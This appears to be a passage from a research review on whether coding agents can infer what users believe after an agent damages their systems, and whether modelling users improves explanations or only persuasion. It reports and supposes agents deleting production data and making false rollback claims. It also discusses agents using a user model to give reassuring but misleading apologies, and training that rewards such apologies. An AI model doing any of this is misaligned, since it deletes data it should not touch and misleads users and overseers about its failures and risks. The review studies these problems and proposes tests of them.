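A direct test would give an agent a known reason for an ordinary-looking mistake. Researchers could have an agent work in a copy of a company's systems and, as it reads the name of a storage volume, inject one of two ideas: that the volume holds only test data, or that the user has already approved deleting it. They would keep only the runs in which the injection led the agent to delete the volume and the agent wrote nothing that revealed which idea it had received. They would then switch off the injection and ask the agent which of the two reasons it had acted on.

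A different model with the same log, or a fresh copy of the agent, could only guess and should be right half the time. If the agent is right clearly more often, it has information about its own reasons that the log doesn't contain. Telling 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 runs. The agent should also answer an open question about its reasons before it hears the two options. The main obstacle is that experiments so far have mostly injected single words, and Lindsey leaves open whether the method extends to whole statements such as "this volume holds only test data".

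## Can the user's beliefs be inferred from what the user says and does?

An agent that could report exactly why it deleted a volume would still need to know what its user thinks happened. Users rarely say this directly. After an accident they ask for something, complain, try to fix the problem themselves or go quiet, and the agent has to infer from that what they believe.

### Working backwards from an action

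Inverse planning is an account of how people do this with one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and vision has to get from the image back to the scene. In the same way, planning turns beliefs and goals into actions, and an observer has to get from the actions back to the beliefs and goals. Bayes' rule describes the step back:

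P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

P(belief), the prior, is how probable the observer thought the belief was before seeing the action. P(action | belief), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person held that belief. The observer multiplies the two for each possible belief and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The 2009 model inferred only goals. Its characters could see the whole maze they moved through, so their beliefs about it were always true. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it to check a parking spot behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers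 inferred from his walk that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared on the screen.

The 2017 model assumes that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs sensibly, and chooses actions that should get him what he wants with little effort. To allow for mistakes, the model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected value to him. The higher β is, the more reliably he picks the best action. Baker and colleagues chose the β that best fitted the viewers' judgements.

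The model's conclusions closely matched the viewers'. But the student was a triangle on a screen, with no actual beliefs to check those conclusions against. The experiments therefore show how people infer what others believe, but not how often they are right.

The situations were also very simple. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* praises the 2017 model only as applied to constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) say in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that every such model so far covers a particular agent doing one task. They propose a programming language, with words such as "knows" and "wants", for writing new models as new situations come up. A model written in this language would still need facts about the situation from elsewhere.

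### "Can you restore staging?"

Suppose an agent has deleted a volume that staging and production shared, and the user writes "Can you restore staging?" Either the user thinks only staging is gone, or they know production is gone too. Before the message, the agent gave the first possibility a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

The agent assumes that a user who thinks only staging is gone would send this message with probability 0.5. A user who knew about production would probably ask for production first, so the agent puts the probability of that user sending this message at 0.1. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability that the user thinks only staging is gone rises to 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88.

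But people under stress often name the wrong thing. If a user who knew about production would still send this message with probability 0.4, the second product is 0.16, and the probability that the user doesn't know is 0.30 / 0.46 = 0.65. That is only slightly higher than the 0.6 the agent assigned before it read the message.

| The agent's assumption about users who know production is gone | Chance that they write "Can you restore staging?" | Resulting probability that this user thinks only staging is gone |
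|---|---|---|
| They choose their words carefully | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Stress often makes them name the wrong thing | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Either of the above, with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The user's words are the same in every row and are only weak evidence of which row is right. If the agent first thought the two assumptions equally likely, the message would raise the probability of the stress assumption only from 50% to 57.5%.

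The 2017 model would represent stress as a lower β. Suppose a user who knows about both losses can make only two requests, and asking for production is worth d more to them than asking for staging. The probability that they ask for staging is then 1 / (1 + e^(βd)), which is 0.1 when βd is 2.2 and 0.4 when βd is 0.4. An agent can't learn from the food-truck experiments which value of β suits someone whose company has just gone offline.

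Lowering β also treats mistakes as random, and they may not be. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) that people often act from habit, so an observer who treats every action as part of a plan will misread some actions. For example, a developer who has worked in staging all day may type "staging" without thinking.

### Why more watching doesn't settle it

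*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent can't learn its user's preferences just by watching their behaviour for longer. The paper divides a person into a reward function R, which covers what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

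For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner produces that behaviour from those wants, because a planner can ignore the wants and output the behaviour regardless. For example, a user who wants staging back and asks for it sensibly will write "Can you restore staging?", and so will a user who wants staging to stay lost but always does the opposite of what would help. The two would also act alike in every other situation, so the ambiguity remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in any circumstances.

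Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out absurd ones, such as the second user. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One describes a person who wants nothing and has a planner that lists what they do. Another describes a person whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. Either program needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to include. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person has the opposite wants and plans against them, also adds very little length.

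They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. They support this with examples from psychology.

The theorem separates wants from planning and doesn't treat beliefs on their own. But Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the causes of bad decisions, so in their scheme beliefs belong to the planner, and the same difficulty applies to them. Suppose a user keeps pressing the rollback button for a database that rollback can't restore. The user may believe that it will work, or may know that it won't and press it anyway, out of desperation or to show a manager that something is being done. Each of these three explanations combines a belief, a want and a way of reasoning, and all of them predict the same clicks.

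People still interpret one another's behavior every day, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible. They call these normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation alone. An agent can use them too, but its developers have to choose them, and the staging example shows how much one choice can matter.

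### Assumptions and questions that help

A few assumptions rule out most absurd explanations of what a user says and does after a deletion. People want their data back. They believe what they have just seen on their screens until they see or hear something different. They don't know about events that nobody has shown them.

The assumption about what people have seen is especially useful because an agent may be able to check it. If a log shows that the user opened the production site two minutes ago and got an error page, the agent should be nearly certain that the user knows production is down, however the user words the request.

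The agent can also ask the user. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person with medication. At a routine check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the medicine. They may think they have already taken it, be unsure, or be avoiding the subject. The robot keeps all three explanations, with a level of confidence for each, rather than recording that the person is bad at taking medicine. It then asks whether they have taken it today. Gena hasn't tested the framework, and warns that such systems could read too much into people's behaviour. She wants the systems to show users what they have inferred and let users dispute it.

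In the staging example, the agent could ask "Is production still working for you?" Suppose a user who thinks only staging is gone says yes with probability 0.9, and a user who knows about production says yes with probability 0.05. A yes then raises the probability that the user thinks only staging is gone from 0.88 to 0.99, or from 0.65 to 0.97. The assumption about stress, which made a large difference before, now makes almost none. The answer is informative even if it's false, because the agent wants to know what the user believes.

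Asking the user a question also assumes that they will answer honestly and to the point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. But when the question is whether a website works, assuming an honest answer is much safer than relying on any theory of how people phrase requests under stress. Sometimes the agent needs neither a theory nor a question. It can write "Production is gone too", which takes a user who already knows a few seconds to read.

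### What a complaint is evidence of

If a user writes "You deleted the wrong database," the complaint is evidence about both what the agent did and what the user believes it did. The agent may have made a mistake, the user may have misunderstood what the agent did, or both.

Suppose that, before the complaint, there was a 10% chance that the agent had erred and, independently, a 20% chance that the user had misunderstood. The probability that the user complains is 60% if the agent has erred, 30% if there is only a misunderstanding, and 1% if there is neither. Bayes' rule gives the following.

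| | Before the complaint | After the complaint | If the log then shows no error | If the log then shows an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent erred | 10% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| The user misunderstood | 20% | 54% | 88% | 20% |

The complaint makes both an agent error and a user misunderstanding more likely. Evidence for one then makes the other less likely, so an agent that checks its log for an error also learns how likely it is that the user misunderstood. If it finds no error, it should look for the misunderstanding, since repeating that it did nothing wrong won't correct the false belief that caused the complaint. If it does find an error, the error explains the complaint, and the chance of a misunderstanding returns to what it was before the complaint, which is still one in five. Crane, for example, was right that the agent had deleted his data, but the data turned out to be recoverable.

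People seem to draw this kind of double inference. In the experiments in *What people learn from punishment*, participants saw how an authority responded to an act, then revised their views of both how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives were. Their prior beliefs affected how much they revised these views. A single inverse planning model predicted both revisions, including in scenarios that weren't used to fit it. A complaint differs from a punishment, but in both cases an observer has to judge how much of the reaction is due to the act and how much to the person reacting.

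Some systems built on explicit models use only half of this evidence. The wheelchair robot that Besch and colleagues tested corrects its own record when the user contradicts it, as if every complaint showed a robot error. Model reconciliation is based on the opposite assumption, that any disagreement comes from a gap in the user's model.

### Users who notice a mistake and don't show it

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could tell from a person's face and movements that something had gone wrong. It used 240 conversations, in which 40 people each discussed six recipes with a social robot called Furhat. The robot followed a script with four kinds of deliberate mistake: interrupting, saying too much, saying too little, and making irrelevant remarks. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, the person pressed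 a button to show whether the utterance had seemed like a mistake or out of place. The study therefore recorded what the users themselves thought, whereas earlier studies had relied on outside judges or on the script.

The researchers cut the videos into 2,600 short exchanges, of which users had marked 27.2% as mistakes. They then trained several versions of a classifier on the users' faces. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of classifier scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused.

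Human observers did no better on the real conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. Users had marked six of these as mistakes. The observers judged 56% of the exchanges correctly on average. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They spotted half of the marked mistakes but also saw mistakes in 41% of the other exchanges. At those rates, the chance that an exchange contains a real mistake is about 34% when an observer reports one and about 27% when the observer doesn't, compared with 30% before the observer judges it.

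Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, and they advise designers to ask for feedback where they need it. The videos were silent, which limits this conclusion because users may have objected in words. The researchers acknowledge that the button may also have given users less reason to react visibly, and a clumsy remark about a recipe had no consequences for users. The classifier was tested on only a tenth of the exchanges, which probably came from about four people.

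A coding agent usually has no video, but it does have the user's words, which this study left out. The study is still a reason for an agent not to take silence for approval, because a user who hasn't objected may have noticed nothing, or may have noticed a problem and moved on.

### What language models infer from stories

Most research on whether language models can track beliefs uses short stories. In a typical false-belief task, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. To pass, the model has to predict that the character will look in the original place.

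*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known early result, by Kosinski. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) instead reports that Kosinski found the older GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks, matching nine-year-olds. The difference may be because the survey draws on an earlier version of his work.

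Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model has to predict what the person thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed the altered one. It seemed to be repeating the answer to the familiar version, although it might also have failed to infer that the person could see through the bag.

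FANToM, another benchmark from 2023, based its questions on conversations instead of stories. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) cites it among evaluations where models that handle standard tasks do badly once the setting changes.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) calls the question contested and cites work by Trott and colleagues on 41 open models. Larger models' answers depended more on what a character could be expected to know, but the statistics of language didn't fully account for the same effect in people.

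### Rebuilding what the user saw

Qian and colleagues think that models often misjudge what a character believes because they answer from the whole story, when the character has seen only part of it. For each event, their method, UserHarness, separately records what is now true, what the character could observe, what the character therefore believes, and what the character will do given that belief and their goal. The recorded beliefs change only when the character sees or hears something new. To answer a question, the system compares each possible answer with these records and rejects any that would require the character to know something they never observed.

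Qian and colleagues tested it on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. They also ran the system's rules with no language model at all.

| Test | GPT-5.4, asked directly | Rules with no model | GPT-5.4 with UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| BigToM | 87% | 7% | 98% |
| MMToM-QA | 49% | 91% | 98% |
| MuMA-ToM | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Hi-ToM | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| Average | 73% | 76% | 96% |

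When asked directly, GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, still gets more than a quarter of these questions wrong. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did better, averaging 78%. Telling GPT-5.4 to organise its reasoning around observations, beliefs and goals raised its average only to 78%. Most of the improvement came when a program kept the records and the model had to answer from them.

The scores are weaker evidence of how well models understand people. On the four tests other than BigToM, the rules averaged 93% with no model, and adding GPT-5.4 raised this only to 95%. With UserHarness, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 92%, against 96% for the best model, Claude Opus. Qian and colleagues suggest that some of these tests may overstate models' theory of mind. They refined the rules using the test stories, though not the answers, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar stories.

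Models also judged the system's work badly. When Qian and colleagues let a model overrule the records whenever it thought they were wrong, accuracy fell with every model they tried. Many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct, and the models missed most of the incorrect ones. Under the normal procedure, the remaining errors came mainly from nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, and from predictions of what people would do next.

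An agent could keep the same kind of records after an accident. Suppose it deletes the shared volume, the user opens the staging page and sees an error, and a monitoring service then emails the user that production is down. If the user hasn't read the email, the agent would record that the user believes only staging is gone. But a coding agent usually can't see which pages its user has open or which emails they have read, whereas a story's narrator says who was in the room. UserHarness reasons well from known observations, but an agent often struggles mainly because it doesn't know what the user has observed.

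### What the user thinks the agent knows

Users also form beliefs about what the agent believes, and these can be wrong too. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people each watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. About 29 of the viewers (19%) explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it.

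Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots like Pepper mostly act on beliefs about objects and have no working theory of mind. If so, these viewers credited Pepper with a belief about a human that the robot couldn't hold. The same viewers were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. This correlation suggests that people's beliefs about what a machine knows go along with differences in how they treat it, though people who see robots as shrewd may simply bargain harder.

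Such beliefs also affect what users say. A user who knows that production is gone may ask only about staging because they assume the agent is already restoring production. Suppose half of the users who know about production assume this and send the staging message with probability 0.6, while the other half send it with probability 0.1 as before. The probability that the user thinks only staging is gone is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.02) = 0.68, even without stress, and there is a 27% chance that the user is counting on a repair that the agent hasn't started.

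An agent that considers only what users believe about the database can't represent this last possibility. UserHarness could in principle represent it as a nested belief, but it handles nested beliefs worst. Asking "Is production still working for you?" wouldn't reveal it either, because every user who knows about the loss would answer no. The agent would have to say what it knows and what it is doing, for example that it has only just found out about the loss and hasn't begun to restore production.

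### What would settle the question

None of these experiments asked real users what they believed after an agent had damaged something of theirs, and then checked whether the agent could infer those beliefs. Researchers could do this with developers working in a copy of a company's systems. They would stage a failure, let each developer talk to the agent, and then ask the developer privately what was lost, whether it could be recovered, and what the agent knew about it. The agent would estimate how likely the developer was to give each possible answer.

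A suitable score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the agent's probability for a belief and o is 1 if the user held it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose users name the wrong thing under stress, so that only 65% of those who write "Can you restore staging?" think that production is safe. An agent that answers 0.88 each time will score 0.28. An agent that ignores the message and answers 0.6, its prior, will score 0.23. An agent with this wrong model of human behaviour would therefore do better to ignore the message. A few dozen such messages would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 65% from one of 88%.

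The researchers should compare the agent with people who read the same conversation, and with a fixed guess based on what most users believe. They should also repeat the test twice, once allowing the agent to ask a single question and once giving it a log of the pages the user opened. If agents do poorly from the conversation alone but well after one question, developers should focus on getting them to ask good questions. If the log helps more, the agent mainly lacks information about what users have seen, and better reasoning about minds won't make up for that.

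## Does knowing the user's beliefs improve the explanation?

Suppose an agent has correctly inferred that its user thinks only staging is gone, when production is gone too. It could still reply "I'm restoring staging now", which answers the request but leaves the user unaware of the production loss. It could restore both without telling the user, which doesn't correct the belief. It could also use what it knows about the user to write a reassuring but false message that the user accepts. Inferring a belief, acting on it and leaving the user better informed are therefore different abilities, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

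### Knowing a belief and ignoring it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can infer a person's belief also use it to predict and judge what that person does. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and heads for the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, once it is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The correct answer to the first question is enough to work out the other two.

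Language models wrote the 1,147 stories, and the researchers kept a story only if three people judged every part of it valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
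| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

GPT-4o mini correctly identified that the character was unaware in 93.0% of the stories but predicted the right action in only 40.6%. In at least 52.4% of the stories, it therefore got the character's awareness right but the action wrong. Guessing would score about 50%, so it can't explain scores this low. The models tended to answer as if the character knew what the models had been told, perhaps because a detail mentioned in a story usually affects what happens next.

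These models are old, but GPT-5, which the researchers added later, shows the same gap. It scored above 95% on awareness and at least 30% lower on behaviour, although it reasons before answering. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview got more than 80% of the behaviour questions right. An agent with this weakness could tell a researcher that its user hasn't heard about the production outage, then mention "the production outage" in passing in a message to that user.

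### Requests that rest on a mistake

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on users who, unlike Mary, ask the model for help, and whose requests rest on a false belief. In one example, a program stops with a missing-module error. The user concludes that the package isn't installed and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

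Such requests seem to be common. In an exploratory analysis of real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the users' goals. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly they followed the instructions or just asked for clarification.

The benchmark has 390 invented cases about software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. The researchers first asked each model for the user's belief and for a solution in separate calls. They then used a single call that told the model to infer what the user believed and what kind of person they were, and to use both in its solution. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four fields.

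| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, told to use the user's beliefs | The same, after 10 turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
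| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Telling models to use the user's beliefs improved every model's average solution. Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 when told to reason step by step instead. Giving models the user's actual belief or profile also generally helped, while giving them the belief and profile of a user from another case made their solutions worse on average. This is the best evidence so far that modeling the user can improve what an agent does.

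A longer conversation helped far more than the instruction did. But the extra turns also contain evidence about the problem itself, so this result doesn't show how much knowing the user's beliefs matters.

Another limitation of the benchmark is that every user in it is mistaken, so a model that always doubted the user would never lose points for it. Real users are sometimes right when the agent is wrong, as Lemkin was when he tried the rollback. An agent instructed to look for the user's false beliefs might argue with such a user, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often that would happen. The automated judge, Qwen3.8 27B, was also one of the models in the table, though its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.

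Training can give a model some of the benefit of the instruction. Ruan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 8B for inferring the user's belief and profile correctly and for solving the problem. With 10 turns of conversation, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each field. In one case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on wrong certificate paths. The original model helped tidy up the paths, while the trained one found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings.

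But an agent can solve the problem without correcting the user's mistaken belief. If it switches to the right Python environment without comment, the error goes away, but the user will ask for another reinstallation next time. The benchmark's score includes how well an answer handles the mistaken belief, but no users read the answers, so it can't show whether anyone's belief changed.

### Correcting what people think the agent knows

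In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) did test their agent on people. The agent estimates what a person thinks it knows as that person teaches it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape. A rule might put red cards in the first bin and blue cards in the second, and allow green cards in either. The teacher can't state the rule. They place one card at a time, and the agent comments after each. The session ends once the agent knows the rule and the teacher says that it does.

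Two habits can easily lead a teacher to believe that the agent has understood a rule when it hasn't. People who teach a colour rule tend to keep placing red and blue cards because those look most like the rule, even though other cards would do more to rule out the alternatives. This is an example of the representativeness heuristic. They also expect the agent's comments to be about the rule they have in mind, which is a form of confirmation bias.

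The agent therefore keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly such biases affect them. After each card, it gives more weight to the models that predicted that choice. For each feature of the rule, it then compares two numbers:

gap = |what the teacher thinks the agent's confidence is − the agent's actual confidence|.

Suppose the agent is 50% sure that the rule is about shape, but its most heavily weighted model of the teacher implies that the teacher thinks the agent is 90% sure. The gap is 0.4. The agent averages such gaps over its models of the teacher, giving more weight to features that are likely to be part of the rule. If the average is large enough, the agent says something like "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and adds that the rule could still be about fill.

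Thirty people each taught three versions of the agent. The full version had a model of the teacher, and the other two did not. Those two could also make two statements at once, one when the full version would have done so and the other at random, because otherwise the full version might have done better just by saying more. After two-statement comments, people chose more informative cards with the full version than with either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

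The user model improved how people taught, but there was no clear evidence that it gave them a more accurate idea of what the agent knew. A teacher who tries to end the session too early thinks the agent knows the rule when it doesn't, and one who keeps placing cards after the agent has learned the rule has made the opposite mistake. Early attempts to stop were somewhat rarer with the full version, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the number of unnecessary cards didn't differ. Teachers also weren't more confident that they understood what the agent knew. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught this agent better without necessarily being aware of it.

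They also acknowledge that the task is a toy, that they modelled only two biases, and that the method needs too much computation for more complex tasks. The card game has only 24 possible sorting rules, but there is no comparably short list of what a user might believe a coding agent has read, remembers and has permission to do. Even in the card game, the researchers used the model only to track beliefs and didn't have the agent plan ahead with it.

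An earlier cooking study offers weaker support. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), people made apple juice with a robot in a video game. The robot inferred each person's plan by working backwards from their movements, as in inverse planning. Whenever that plan seemed to differ from its own, the robot explained what both of them should be doing. A second group got explanations after 9.3 seconds without any action, and a third got none.

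People whose robot modelled their plans finished the first order faster than those who got no explanations (p = 0.044). But the overall test across the three groups wasn't significant (p = 0.152), and neither was the comparison with the timer, which needs no model of the user (p = 0.120). By the second order, the groups barely differed. The analysis included only 27 people. Gao and colleagues had dropped two others from the group without explanations because they got lost and never finished, which probably made the explanations look less useful than they were.

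People did find the robot that modelled their plans more helpful. However, like model reconciliation, the game treats every difference as the person's mistake.

### Explaining failures without a user model

User studies of robot failures show how much an explanation can achieve without a model of the individual user. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people a simulated robot that failed to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. The 70 people in the analysis tried to name the cause and remedy of six failures without explanations, then of 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none. The researchers measured how much their answers improved.

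The explanations differed in whether they gave the reason for the failure and whether they mentioned the last step that worked. "Robot could not find the object" does neither. The fullest kind says that the robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view. People who heard the reason improved significantly more at naming causes than people who heard only which action had failed. The fullest explanations did best overall, and their advantage over no explanation was largest when the fault was inside the robot, where nobody could see it. In a second study, with 41 people, explanations generated by a neural network worked about as well as the handwritten ones.

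This before-and-after design is good, but naming the cause was easy because a person who had just read that the object was hidden from view could repeat it. Choosing the remedy took a little more thought, and the evidence for a benefit there was weaker.

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) found that a true explanation can also spread a false belief. In an online study, 186 people watched videos of a robot that was supposed to put a screw in a tray. In one video, the screw bin was empty. Depending on the group, the robot said only that it couldn't complete its task, that it couldn't pick up a screw because it had failed to detect one (a "reactive" explanation), or that a condition it had checked made the task impossible (a "proactive" explanation).

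| Explanation | Said the bin was empty (correct) | Said the robot failed to detect screws that were there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 5% |
| Reactive | 38% | 52% |
| Proactive | 63% | 27% |

The reactive explanation was true, because the robot hadn't detected a screw. It raised the share of people who gave the right answer, but it raised the share who gave one particular wrong answer far more, from 5% to 52%. Without an explanation, the most common answer was "not sure". Across all three kinds of failure in the study, people also trusted the robot more after a reactive explanation than after none, and were more confident that they had named the cause correctly. A developer who measured only trust and confidence would have concluded that the reactive explanation was a clear improvement.

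The proactive explanations came earlier and also gave a better reason, so the study can't separate the effects of timing and content. But the wrong answers suggest where a user model could help. "I couldn't detect a screw" misleads people who assume the bin is full. A robot that expected this assumption and knew the bin was empty could have said so.

### More convincing, or more accurate?

The same knowledge about users can make a false explanation more persuasive. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) presents a formal theory that makes this danger easy to see. It defines a statement as an explanation of a fact for a listener if accepting the statement leads the listener to believe the fact without contradicting themselves. In the paper's example, Mary explains a wet floor to her two housemates. Bob knows about the hole in the roof but not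 the rain, so she tells him that it rained, while Tom knows about the rain but not the hole, so she tells him about the hole.

Mary could also tell Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor. She knows this is false, but if Bob believes it, it explains the wet floor to him just as well. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate standard for preferring one explanation to another, and they require only that speakers believe what they say. The Replit agent's statement about rollback would have met this standard if the agent believed it.

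Another of their standards is plausibility, and one way to measure it is by how little the listener has to change their mind. But a user who is badly wrong may need to change their mind a lot, and an agent that looked for the explanation requiring the least change would tend to leave the user's other mistakes uncorrected.

Experiments with language models confirm that wording can change people's confidence without any change in accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right, based only on the question and the model's explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Between 50% and 63% were correct, because the researchers had picked questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident.

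The study compares these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two match the models' accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the models' accuracy when given the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

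Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with wording that signalled low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed. This supports the main reply to the worry about persuasion, that an agent can't correct misplaced trust without some idea of how much the user trusts it and how its words will affect that trust. The correction relied on a general assumption about how people read such phrases rather than a profile of each person, but it did require the model to have a reasonable sense of when it was likely to be right.

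The reply and the worry are compatible, because an agent can use a user model either to reassure the user or to inform them. Suppose the agent explains a mistake, and the user then estimates the chance that it will make the same mistake again. To reassure the user, the agent would choose the explanation that makes this estimate as low as possible, whereas to inform them, it would choose the one that brings the estimate closest to its own best estimate. In both cases, it needs a user model to predict how each explanation would affect the user's estimate.

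Suppose p is 40%. If the agent apologised and promised to be careful, the user's estimate of p would drop to 10%, whereas if it said "my token still gives me access to production", the estimate would be 45%. The reassuring agent therefore apologises, and the informing agent mentions the token. An agent with no user model might also apologise out of habit, without ever realising how misleading the apology was.

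Training could push an agent towards either goal. If developers reward explanations that users rate highly, and users prefer to hear that the problem is over, training will favour the apology. A better user model would then make the agent better at misleading people. Rewarding the agent for making the difference between q and p as small as possible avoids this, but only if p is accurate, because an agent that is wrong about itself will pass its mistake on to the user.

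### Predicting the next failure

Researchers can test whether an explanation has informed users or only convinced them by asking users, before and after it, to predict the agent's next failures. This is like the test by Mayne and colleagues, except that the predictions would come from users who had just seen the agent fail.

Before and after the explanation, each user would estimate the chance that the agent will fail at each of a list of new tasks. The researchers would run the agent on the same tasks and score the estimates by the average of (p − o)², the formula used in the proposed test of whether an agent can infer beliefs. Here p is the user's estimate, and o is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it succeeded. The benefit of the explanation is the score before it minus the score after it.

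In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, an agent fails only the three that give it a token with access to production.

| When the user makes the estimates | Estimated chance of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 30% for every task | 0.21 |
| After an apology that the user accepts | 5% for every task | 0.27 |
| After a confession that alarms the user | 90% for every task | 0.57 |
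| After an explanation about the token | 80% for the three tasks, 10% for the others | 0.02 |

The apology and the alarming confession both make the user's predictions worse, even though the apology would probably earn the best trust rating and the confession may sound the most honest. Before any explanation, the user has the overall failure rate exactly right but can't tell which tasks are risky. Only the explanation about the token supplies that information, which the user needs to decide which tasks to hand over.

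To find out what the user model contributes, the researchers should compare four groups of users: those who get no explanation, a standard one, one fitted to their own beliefs, or one fitted to someone else's. The last group corresponds to the mismatched beliefs in the test by Ruan and colleagues. If fitted explanations raise users' trust but don't help them predict any better than standard ones do, the user model is helping the agent to persuade. All four groups can face the same tasks even if their conversations differ, which avoids part of the evaluation problem that Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe for agentic interpretability.

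The agent mustn't see the test tasks, or it could coach users on the answers without explaining anything. The researchers would also have to choose tasks on which the agent fails fairly often, since if failures are very rare, a user can predict well by always saying the agent will succeed. And the study would have to be larger than the ones above. If the benefit varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average difference of 0.05 between two groups takes about 140 people in each.

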